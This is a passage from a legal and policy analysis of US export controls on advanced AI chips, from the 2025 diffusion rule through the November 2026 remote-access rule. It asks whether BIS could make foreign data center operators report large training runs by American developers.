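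BIS also wanted American companies to keep their technological lead, which it described as a national security interest in itself, and it acknowledged that American developers might need large clusters abroad. This helps to explain why the rule was so lenient toward American developers renting in allied countries. BIS saw their access to computing power as something to protect, and nothing in the rule suggests that BIS wanted regular reports on their training runs.

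Chip companies saw the rule as a threat to their sales. On the day BIS announced it, NVIDIA complained that the government had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push customers in friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers, but he was less troubled by the security standards.

The complaint about secrecy had some basis, because BIS put the rule into effect before inviting public comments, as ECRA allows. The Federal Register (2025) later recorded 67 comments. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process, which meant consultation within the government. BIS expected the rule to generate 800 additional submissions from companies.

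Partner governments objected to the ranking of countries. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the rule restricted some EU members' access to chips, and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the allied list. A German operator using the allied exception would have needed BIS's permission to rent its chips to a Polish developer for a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not to rent them to an American developer.

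This seems a fair criticism of a rule meant to build trust with partners, though BIS could answer that it had to set a cutoff somewhere and that countries could earn larger allocations. The criticism is a weaker argument against customer reporting, because BIS could require an operator in Germany or Poland to report large training runs without limiting how many chips either country could buy.

Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under President Trump, and advised companies to start preparing. BIS gave up the rule less than four months later.

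## From May 2025: sellers' checks and individually negotiated licenses

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. BIS justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not specifically criticize the customer lists or the data center security standards.

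BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later, but gave no dates. In the meantime, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The announcement did not change the text of the regulations, so a seller still formally needed a license or an exception to send H100s to Germany. In practice, BIS returned to the October 2023 country rules, which required neither for an ordinary buyer in Germany.

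In place of the rule, BIS asked chip sellers to check their buyers in all countries more closely, and the US government negotiated the largest Gulf sales one company at a time.

### What BIS asked sellers to check

BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. One warned companies about using Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. The other two concerned American chips in foreign data centers.

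BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed three activities that might need a license:

- shipping chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train AI models for customers headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau
- changing the use or user of chips that such a company already has, so that they train models for those customers
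- helping with such training, if the helper is a US person.

A license was required only if the person involved had knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company that trained a shopping model for a Chinese retailer would not have needed one on these grounds. But BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such purposes, even if they had broken no rule. That threat covered far more than the license requirement, since almost any capable model could support military intelligence.

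The companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave sellers eleven new red flags. Most help a seller work out whether a buyer is a real business with a real use for the chips. Examples include a residential address, almost no online presence, and a data center without enough power and cooling. The last red flag applies when a cloud provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

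To give this assurance honestly, an operator would have to know where all its users were headquartered, including the American ones. But the seller would receive only a statement ruling out certain kinds of users, without learning who the actual users were.

BIS also recommended checks on new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which includes Germany but not the United Arab Emirates. The seller should find out when the buyer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed certification of who will use the chips and for what. The data center should attest in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS suggested that sellers visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the attestation.

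Data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserved extra scrutiny, because they could supply enough computing power to train models for companies in countries of concern. The example operator's 30,000 H100s alone would draw about 21 megawatts at 700 watts each, about twice that level.

BIS suggested that cloud providers also attest that they were not giving anyone access to the chips to train models for parties headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It suggested that they promise to follow the EAR and pass the EAR's requirements on to their own customers. BIS warned that a buyer's unwillingness to sign might be a red flag.

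### Why a seller's check is not a reporting condition

A&O Shearman pointed out that these documents are not regulations, but it expected BIS to scrutinize all transactions in advanced chips, including those between foreign companies. Sellers could not safely ignore the documents, because BIS had told exporters not to "self-blind" and a company that overlooked a published red flag would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

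Still, the duty fell on the seller, which makes most of its checks before shipping, whereas a license condition can bind the operator for as long as it has the chips. If the American developer signed its rental contract a year after delivery, the seller might never hear of it. BIS did warn that a later change of use could need a license, but only for the restricted purposes in the policy statement.

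The checks also depended on suspicion. An American developer with American owners and a known business would not have raised any of the eleven red flags, and naming it as a customer would have helped an operator reassure a seller. BIS did suggest that sellers ask for the end user's name when the end user was not the buyer, and a cautious seller might have asked for the name of a developer renting the whole site. Even then, the name would have gone into the seller's files, and the guidance did not ask sellers to send BIS their customers' certifications or report sales that had raised no concerns.

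So the operator would probably have identified the developer, at least well enough to know where it was headquartered. But the operator would have had no reason to refuse the developer, and nobody would have reported the training run.

One advantage of the guidance over license conditions was that it applied even to sales in Germany that needed no license, because BIS addressed it to sellers dealing with "domestic or foreign" customers.

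### Gulf licenses

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia were different because their data centers needed licenses. BIS could ask for almost anything in return, but it published very little about what it asked for.

American companies got permission first. Microsoft received licenses for its Emirati data centers under President Biden and again in September 2025 under President Trump. The earlier licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and the later ones allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft said the earlier licenses had cybersecurity and national security conditions and the later ones had "updated and stringent technology safeguards," but it didn't explain either.

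Microsoft was more open about who used the chips. It ran them in its own data centers to give customers access to finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as to Microsoft's own products. It also worked with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to serve Emirati businesses, public bodies and consumers.

Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies had signed a binding agreement developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement commits them to meet or exceed American standards in several areas, including export controls and "Know Your Customer (KYC) best practices". A company following such practices would normally identify all its customers, including Americans. Microsoft's description of the agreement does not mention reporting customers to the US government or refusing them because of their nationality.

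G42 had more difficulty buying chips for itself. In October 2025 the United States approved sales to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The Commerce Department announced approval for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, on November 19, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, which are much more powerful than H100s.

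The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out some details. The department did not disclose what the companies had to report, which might have been the location of every chip, the name of every customer, or both. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publicizing the requirements.

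These licenses are nonetheless the closest thing to a precedent for the condition on the 30,000 chips. The recipients were foreign operators, the US government made the sale of chips depend on their reports, and at least one of them was building for an American developer. G42 (2025) described Stargate UAE as a one-gigawatt cluster that it was building for OpenAI, with Oracle, NVIDIA and other partners. BIS would have needed a report to learn when OpenAI started a large training run there and how many operations the run took, though not to learn that OpenAI was the customer.

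Semafor reported that G42 screened its customers and closely monitored activity in its data centers. Sudden changes in computing use might alert it to a customer building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. If the report is accurate, G42 had already built part of the system that a reporting condition would require. But the report relies heavily on G42, which was trying to win a license at the time. Noticing a large training run is also easier than measuring one. There is no public evidence that G42 had to tell BIS what it noticed.

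G42 later announced plans for a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously verify where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. It also planned to track computing use cryptographically. The chips would sit inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of access controls, staff checks and activity logs that it had developed under the guidance of both governments. If US officials were allowed to see such logs, the logs could help them check a developer's account of its training run. G42 promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which might mean anything from a live data feed to an occasional meeting.

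The plan was still at an early stage in spring 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as operational but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture.

### The Emirates after July 2026

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for many of these sales. BIS (2026) described the change as "enhanced favorable treatment" for the Emirates. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that a supplier could now send advanced chips without a license to recipients on a new list in the EAR. The list included Emirati government agencies, several American AI companies with their subsidiaries, and G42 and its cloud company Core42. Other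 companies in the Emirates could ask BIS to add them.

The new rule weakened BIS's ability to require reporting, because a listed company could buy additional chips without a license that BIS could attach conditions to. It may also have weakened the conditions on chips that G42 already had. Under the 2024 data center program, conditions ended when the chips stopped needing a license. If the same was true of G42's license, its reporting requirements could have lapsed less than eight months after the Commerce Department announced them, unless G42 had also accepted them in another agreement.

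BIS could have required customer reports as a condition of staying on the list, but Egan and colleagues do not mention such a requirement. They stress that every end user, not just the buyer, must be on the list. If BIS counted a company renting chips remotely as an end user, a supplier would have needed to know the tenants before shipping, and the operator could have lost its license-free treatment if one of them was an unlisted American developer. If BIS counted only the company running the machines, the developer's identity would not have affected that treatment. The restrictions on end uses and end users in part 744 of the EAR still applied in both cases.

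BIS set an unusual term under which G42 and Core42 would lose their places on the list if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027. If that means incorporating in the United States, each company would become a US person, and the US government could regulate it without relying on chip exports. The 2024 cloud proposal would still not cover their American customers.

### Customer screening for chips sold to China

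BIS published much more detailed customer terms for China than for the Gulf. Until January 2026, applications to sell advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, if the exporter met a list of conditions. BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year. The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

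The policy explicitly required buyers to screen remote users. In its explanation, BIS said the buyer must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures "to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access to unauthorized parties". A press release from BIS described these more simply as compliance procedures "including customer screening". In the regulation itself, most of the paperwork fell on the exporter applying for the license, which had to:

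- confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and nobody on the Entity List or certain sanctions lists, would get remote access to the chips
- obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS
- give BIS a list of intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there
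- verify that a buyer renting out the chips would not give the barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

These terms would require an operator to check some customers that it does not have to report. A Chinese operator would have to check that an American developer was not a barred party before accepting it as a customer. The developer would appear on the list of remote users only if it was located in one of the eight places or had a parent there, as an American company with a Chinese parent would.

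Another provision might still have brought the developer to BIS's attention. The exporter had to verify that an operator renting out the chips would not transfer model weights trained on them to any end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". If an American developer trained a model in a Chinese data center and wanted to take the weights home, handing them over might have counted as a transfer to an end user. Somebody would then have had to name the developer on the license or ask BIS for permission. But the wording is awkward, and BIS may have meant only to keep models away from undisclosed Chinese users.

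Applicants had to submit the list of remote users with the application, but the rule did not require them to update it as customers changed or to report the size or dates of any training run. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, but a list of intended customers would be of little use for finding a training run arranged after the chips arrived.

The China policy shows that BIS could ask for the names of a foreign operator's customers through the chip seller, even when the operator isn't the applicant. BIS could extend such a list to American developers by changing which countries it covers. Operators might object, however, because the seller would learn who their customers are, and some of those customers might also buy chips directly from the seller.

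## The November 2026 rule: screening customers for ties to embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took eighteen months to produce its promised replacement for the diffusion rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires foreign data center operators to find out who owns their customers, even in countries such as Germany where an ordinary buyer needs no license. But BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, so an operator's duties largely end once it establishes that a customer has no ties to China.

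Earlier controls led to these rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS restricted chip sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers in the region sold the computing power to Chinese companies. Smugglers probably took some of the chips into China, but many Chinese companies didn't need smugglers because renting appeared to be legal. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, but lawyers dispute this.

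The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (Under an executive order, BIS now uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".) WilmerHale took that description of the rule as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

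### When a sale to a data center needs a license

The main new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, concerns companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there (called restricted companies here). A seller needs a license if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that its chips are going to a data center in any country that provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12 million TPP. The control covers advanced AI chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

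The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. The threshold applies to the computing power available to restricted companies, whatever the size of the site. An operator with 30,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, while an operator with 800 would exceed it by renting them all to that company.

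A cluster of 758 H100s is small compared with those used for the largest training runs. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the threshold measures capacity regardless of how long a customer rents it, so a Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s for a week would apparently exceed it.

The rule is less clear about whether operators should add up the computing power of several customers. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power for "companies", but its description of section 744.24 refers to "an entity". Operators might therefore disagree about whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each exceed the threshold together. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

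An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, because BIS counts together any "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked to work as a single resource. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a reseller in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and passes access on to a company in Shanghai, the data center is serving a restricted company even though its contract is with the reseller. The same is true if the Shanghai company rents through a foreign subsidiary, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

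The control also applies after delivery. Suppose a German data center buys chips to serve local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer two years later. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must then get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Under the 2025 guidance, a change like this needed a license only if someone knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the model's purpose generally doesn't matter under the new control.

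The control still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company that knows of a restricted use cannot rely on that exemption. License exceptions are also generally unavailable. BIS decides applications case by case, and it can tell a company that a particular shipment needs a license because the risk of restricted use is too high.

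Operators already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The deadline is for obtaining the license, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on BIS to decide in time. The threat of export restrictions, like the threat of revocation under the 2024 data center program, matters most to operators that want more chips.

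BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which it considers less of a threat to national security. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show each user. The computing power must be used only for such systems, so a Chinese retailer that also trained a chatbot on its rented chips would not qualify. Anyone relying on the exception must file a report with BIS online. This is the closest the control comes to requiring routine reports on what customers do with rented chips, but it applies only to restricted companies.

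### What sellers and operators must find out

A license requirement that depends on knowledge would be easy to evade if sellers could ship without asking questions. BIS therefore requires sellers to make some inquiries and warn their buyers.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient that any later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorization and that the recipient must follow the know-your-customer guidance in the EAR. After this notice, an operator that rents the chips to a restricted company will find it hard to claim that it did not know the rules.

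The seller must also "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how the operator checks its customers, according to a note to the regulation quoted by Holland & Knight. This includes whether persons from Country Group D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The operator can answer only if it has looked into its customers' owners, and BIS separately says that data centers must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers".

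The screening question covers more companies than the license requirement does. A customer's status as a restricted company depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the operator must also ask about owners and anyone else with control. A Chinese investor's 15 percent stake in a California developer would not by itself make the developer a restricted company, but the operator might still have to discover the stake and tell the seller. The 2024 cloud proposal counted shareholders as beneficial owners only if they held at least 25 percent, while Holland & Knight's account of the new note mentions no such minimum. The firm also thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include companies that exercise control without owning a majority. If so, some American companies with influential Chinese investors could be restricted companies.

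BIS expects sellers to keep records of the operator's checks. The phrase "able to provide" suggests that a seller must produce the information when BIS asks, and neither law firm article describes a duty to submit it routinely. The seller will not necessarily receive a customer list. An operator might instead describe its procedures and state that none of its customers has owners from the listed countries. BIS decides whether that is "sufficient", and a seller worried about penalties may insist on names.

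The lawyers disagree about what happens if an operator cannot or will not answer. National Law Review treats this as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight reads the note more strictly, as a presumption that the seller has knowledge of a restricted use and so needs a license. The seller might be able to resolve a red flag with other evidence, such as an independent audit of the data center, but would have to rebut a presumption of knowledge or apply for a license. An operator that refuses to discuss its customers would probably have trouble buying chips under either reading.

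An operator whose national law prohibits it from disclosing customer information would have the same problem. Under the 2024 data center program, it could have omitted the customer list for that reason. The new rule appears to have no such exception, so its supplier may need a license for chips that would not otherwise require one.

### Licenses for particular countries

BIS combined section 744.24, which depends on whom a data center serves, with license requirements that depend on where the data center is. It removed the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement, restored the older country requirements, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning that companies there may pass chips on to China or other places of concern without authorization.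 The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

BIS will decide these applications case by case. It will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

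Suppliers to a Malaysian operator now generally need a license, even if all the operator's customers are Malaysian. BIS can use conditions on that license to require customer reports in Malaysia, an option it does not have in Germany.

American companies have an easier route. A shipment to one of the five countries needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) or the end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there. In return, BIS must receive monthly reports under a new section 743.10. National Law Review gives the deadline as the first business day of the following month and lists what each report must contain:

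- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping number of the chips
- their TPP and quantity
- the date of the transaction.

National Law Review does not say who files the report. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file it, meaning whoever sends or hands over the chips. The report's contents support that reading, since a seller would have the product names, quantities and dates in its own sales records. An American cloud company that ships its own chips to Malaysia would presumably file the report itself.

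The reports cover chip deliveries. If an American-owned data center in Malaysia received 30,000 H100s in March and a customer started a large training run on them in June, BIS would learn about the delivery but not the run. The requirement to name additional end users might cover some cloud customers, if BIS counts a company that rents chips remotely as an end user. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has used the phrase "remote end user" for a customer that takes more than half of a data center's computing power, but it did so when explaining a different control aimed at restricted companies.

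Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates among the countries subject to the license requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the rule mentions only the other five countries. The exception seems to preserve the July 2026 arrangement for preapproved recipients such as G42, so BIS can attach license conditions mainly to sales involving companies that are not preapproved.

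### The American developer and its 30,000 chips

The rule does more than the 2025 guidance to ensure that the operator in the opening example knows its customer. If the operator is German, its country does not trigger a license requirement, but its supplier still has to ask about its customers. The developer plans to rent far more computing power than the threshold. If the developer were a restricted company, the shipment would need a license, so the operator cannot sensibly sign the contract without finding out where the developer is headquartered and who owns it.

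Because indirect access counts, the operator also needs to know whom the developer is working for. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the control can cover a customer from outside Country Group D:5 if it trains models for a company from one of those countries, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The operator might therefore ask the developer to certify that it does none of these things. It would not need to ask how many operations the training run will take or when it will finish.

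It is unclear how operators should apply BIS's words about providing models. Suppose a developer rents computing power to train a model for its own business and later sells access to the model in many countries. BIS might treat the original rental as restricted if one of the buyers is Chinese, but it would then have to decide how much of the computing power was "for" that buyer. Operators could more easily follow a narrower reading that covers only models a developer trains with a Chinese recipient in mind.

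The German operator must identify the American developer but does not have to report what the developer trains. Once the developer has shown that it has American owners and no Chinese client, the operator can rent it the chips for a run of any size. Nobody needs a license, so BIS receives no application describing the run and cannot attach a reporting condition. The recommender report does not apply either, and neither do the monthly reports, because Germany is not one of the five countries. The developer's details stay in the operator's files, and perhaps in the seller's. BIS could ask the seller for its records, but it would first need a reason to look into that sale, and the records might contain nothing about the run.

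If the developer signed its contract a year after the chips arrived, there might be no seller asking questions. The operator would still have to screen the developer, because the operator could need a license if the developer turned out to be a restricted company.

A Malaysian operator's position is different because its supplier needs a license. BIS might learn the developer's name from the application and could approve the sale on condition that the operator reports the run. BIS has not announced a plan to impose such a condition. If the operator were a subsidiary of an American company, the sale could qualify for the exemption, and BIS would receive a monthly report on the chips.

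The Malaysian operator might also try to claim the exemption by arguing that the end user is its tenant, the American developer. If BIS accepted this, the developer's name would probably appear in the monthly report. But the supplier would no longer need a license for the shipment, so BIS could not use a license condition to require a report on the training run.

### The same run for a Chinese client

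Suppose a company in Shanghai hires the American developer to train a model using all 30,000 chips in Germany. BIS's explanation applies directly, and the developer's American ownership makes no difference. The seller needs a license if it has reason to know about the arrangement before it ships the chips. If the chips are already in the data center, the operator or another party making the transfer needs one.

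BIS could hardly assess the application without knowing who the client was, what the model was for and roughly how much computing power the project would use. It could reject the application or approve it on condition that the operator report the size and dates of the run. BIS might learn a lot about this run, while an equally large run for the developer's own use would require no application. The 2024 cloud proposal made nearly the same distinction.

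The client's share of the chips still matters. If the developer used 600 H100s for the Shanghai company and the rest for its own models, the client's share would be about 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. To find this out, the operator would need to see how the developer had divided its work among the chips or rely on what the developer told it. An ordinary check of the developer's identity and owners would not show how it used the chips.

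A developer that concealed its client would be harder to catch. Its ownership records would show only Americans, and the operator might have little evidence besides the developer's certification. Payments from a Chinese account, or engineers logging in from Shanghai, could indicate that a concealed Chinese client was highly probable. If the operator consciously disregarded such signs, BIS could infer that it had knowledge. Without them, the operator could give the seller an incorrect assurance in good faith.

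### The end of the diffusion rule and Data Center VEU

The November rule completes BIS's rescission of the diffusion rule, announced in May 2025. National Law Review and Holland & Knight both report that it removes the control on model weights, the accompanying foreign direct product rule, License Exceptions AIA and LPP, and the entire Data Center VEU program. The November rule also eliminates the diffusion rule's three country groups. BIS therefore no longer has a program that gives data centers easier access to chips in return for customer lists.

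The rescission also ends the data centers' duties to keep usage logs and to get permission for the largest training runs. None of the new duties described by BIS or the law firms depends on the size of a training run.

The rescission changes less for Chinese-owned buyers. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that its policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule did not cover chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The license requirement for those companies predated the diffusion rule, so sellers still had to apply.

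BIS kept the General VEU program and a chip-manufacturing exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that rule, BIS would have a much weaker basis for asking the German operator about its customers.

### Early doubts about whether the checks will work

Holland & Knight expects the rule to place a significant compliance burden on chip designers, exporters, data centers and cloud providers. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer and a distributor before it reaches a data center, which may then rent it to a reseller. The companies at the start of this chain now have to consider customers at the end whom they have never dealt with. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "remote access", even though the term is in the rule's title.

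BIS has advised companies that violated the 2023 rules, as it now interprets them, to disclose this voluntarily. An operator that has served Chinese customers might give evidence against itself if it tells a chip seller honestly who its existing customers are. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, but an operator may not want to be the one to challenge them. Some operators may give vague answers, or stop serving Chinese customers before they next need to buy chips.

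In Malaysia's first response, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1 that officials did not know which companies were importing the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of NVIDIA's data center customers so that customs officials could monitor whether anyone shipped the chips elsewhere. New licenses and monthly reports should give BIS much of this information for future shipments, and BIS could share some of it with Malaysia. They will help less with chips that arrived in Malaysia before the rule took effect.

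Johari told data center companies to go ahead with their projects because the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips. But he plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Electricity figures could help Malaysian officials check whether a site is running roughly as many chips as its operator claims. The officials would still have to rely on operators to learn who was renting those chips.

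## Whether export law allows a condition about US customers

Suppose the operator of the 30,000 chips is in Malaysia, where its supplier now generally needs a license. BIS approves the shipment on condition that the operator reports any customer whose training run exceeds a stated size, and the American developer then rents the whole site. BIS is entitled to the report only if five things are true:

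1. The chips stay under the EAR while they are abroad.
2. BIS may attach conditions, including reports, to permission it could refuse.
3. A condition may govern the renting of computing power as well as the movement of chips.
4. It may concern an American customer with no tie to a country of concern.
5. BIS may use the answers to oversee AI development, or share them with officials who do.

No court appears to have considered such a condition.

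### Chips that are already abroad

ECRA requires the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners move them. US-origin goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. For chips made in Taiwan, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, and in November 2026 it kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

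A Malaysian operator could object that ECRA doesn't specify how much American technology makes a foreign product subject to US jurisdiction, and that a chip made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian company has too thin a connection to the United States. But the Commerce Department had used versions of the foreign direct product rule for decades before Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force. A court would probably want clear evidence before deciding that Congress meant to abandon the rule.

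It is therefore fairly safe to say that export law allows a license condition about US customers, but this power alone does little when a shipment needs no license, such as one to Germany.

### Conditions in return for permission

Section 1754 of ECRA lets the Commerce Secretary impose conditions on American and foreign persons when granting licenses, and require information from them if it is necessary to carry out the statute. Under section 1760, failing to do something a license requires is a violation, so an operator that accepted the condition and then withheld a report could face penalties as well as lose future shipments.

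BIS has often asked for reports in return for easier access to chips. The 2024 data center program required customer lists, and the November 2026 rule exempts American-owned recipients in Malaysia from licensing only if BIS receives monthly reports on the chips.

BIS can refuse a license, but the law limits what it can demand in return for granting one. For example, ECRA prohibits BIS from charging a fee for considering a license application, even if the applicant is willing to pay. An operator could argue more generally that a condition must serve the purposes for which Congress let BIS control the goods.

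A report on how the operator uses licensed chips would normally pass that test. BIS requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia because it fears that companies there will pass chips on to China, and it would struggle to judge that risk without knowing who uses them. The operator would have a stronger objection to a question with no obvious connection to exports, such as whether the developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. So BIS can require reports, but it must be able to justify each question in them under ECRA.

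### Renting is not exporting

The third premise has attracted the most argument, because BIS told cloud companies for years that their service was outside its rules. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. Similarly, BIS held that foreigners could remotely use software on American servers without anyone exporting it, as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

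Cloud companies have based their compliance systems on this advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The operator could argue that if renting out a chip is not an export, BIS has no right to regulate it through an export license.

The 2009 opinion, however, concerned dealings between a cloud company and its customer, while the proposed condition concerns an earlier transaction, in which a supplier ships chips to the operator. Nobody disputes that BIS can regulate that shipment. Before approving it, BIS can ask what the buyer will do with the goods and hold the buyer to the answer. For example, a license for a machine tool might prohibit the buyer from making missile parts with it, even though making parts in a factory is not an export either.

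A direct order requiring every foreign data center to report its largest customers, including data centers that had bought their chips years earlier without a license, would be much harder to defend than a license condition. Such an order would regulate a service that foreign companies perform abroad, and ECRA mostly gives BIS power over items. ECRA also gives BIS power over certain activities of US persons, but the operator is not a US person. A license condition requires no general power over services, because the operator accepted chips that BIS could have withheld, on terms it knew in advance.

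The November rule falls between these cases. BIS uses a conventional end-use control for shipments to data centers that will serve restricted companies. It also requires a license when an operator starts serving such companies later, and justifies this by treating the change of use as an in-country transfer. An operator might reply that it has transferred nothing, because the chips are still in the same racks and belong to the same company. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule as restricting use and remote access, in addition to the controls on the chips themselves.

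BIS's position is weakest for operators that were already serving restricted companies when the rule took effect. The 90-day deadline applies to them even though they have received no new shipment and have not changed how they use the chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition their license would lift. BIS threatens them with future export restrictions, which may mean that it doubts it could punish them for the service alone.

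A condition on the 30,000 chips would avoid these difficulties if BIS attached it before delivery. The operator's duty to report would come from the license, so it would not depend on the operator changing its use of the chips in a way that counts as a transfer.

### BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that some remote access needed a license even before November 2026. It relies on its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS now interprets those words to include a company that buys no chips but is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, which it defines as using more than half of the total computing power.

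At the 30,000-chip site, a Shanghai company renting 16,000 chips would meet this test and one renting 14,000 would not.

The reading is plausible in the clearest cases, such as when an operator orders chips for a new building that it has already promised entirely to one Chinese tenant. One would naturally say those chips are for that tenant. That is less natural when a data center has many customers and one of them uses 51 percent of the computing power. The phrase "for an entity" gives a seller no reason to infer a threshold of half.

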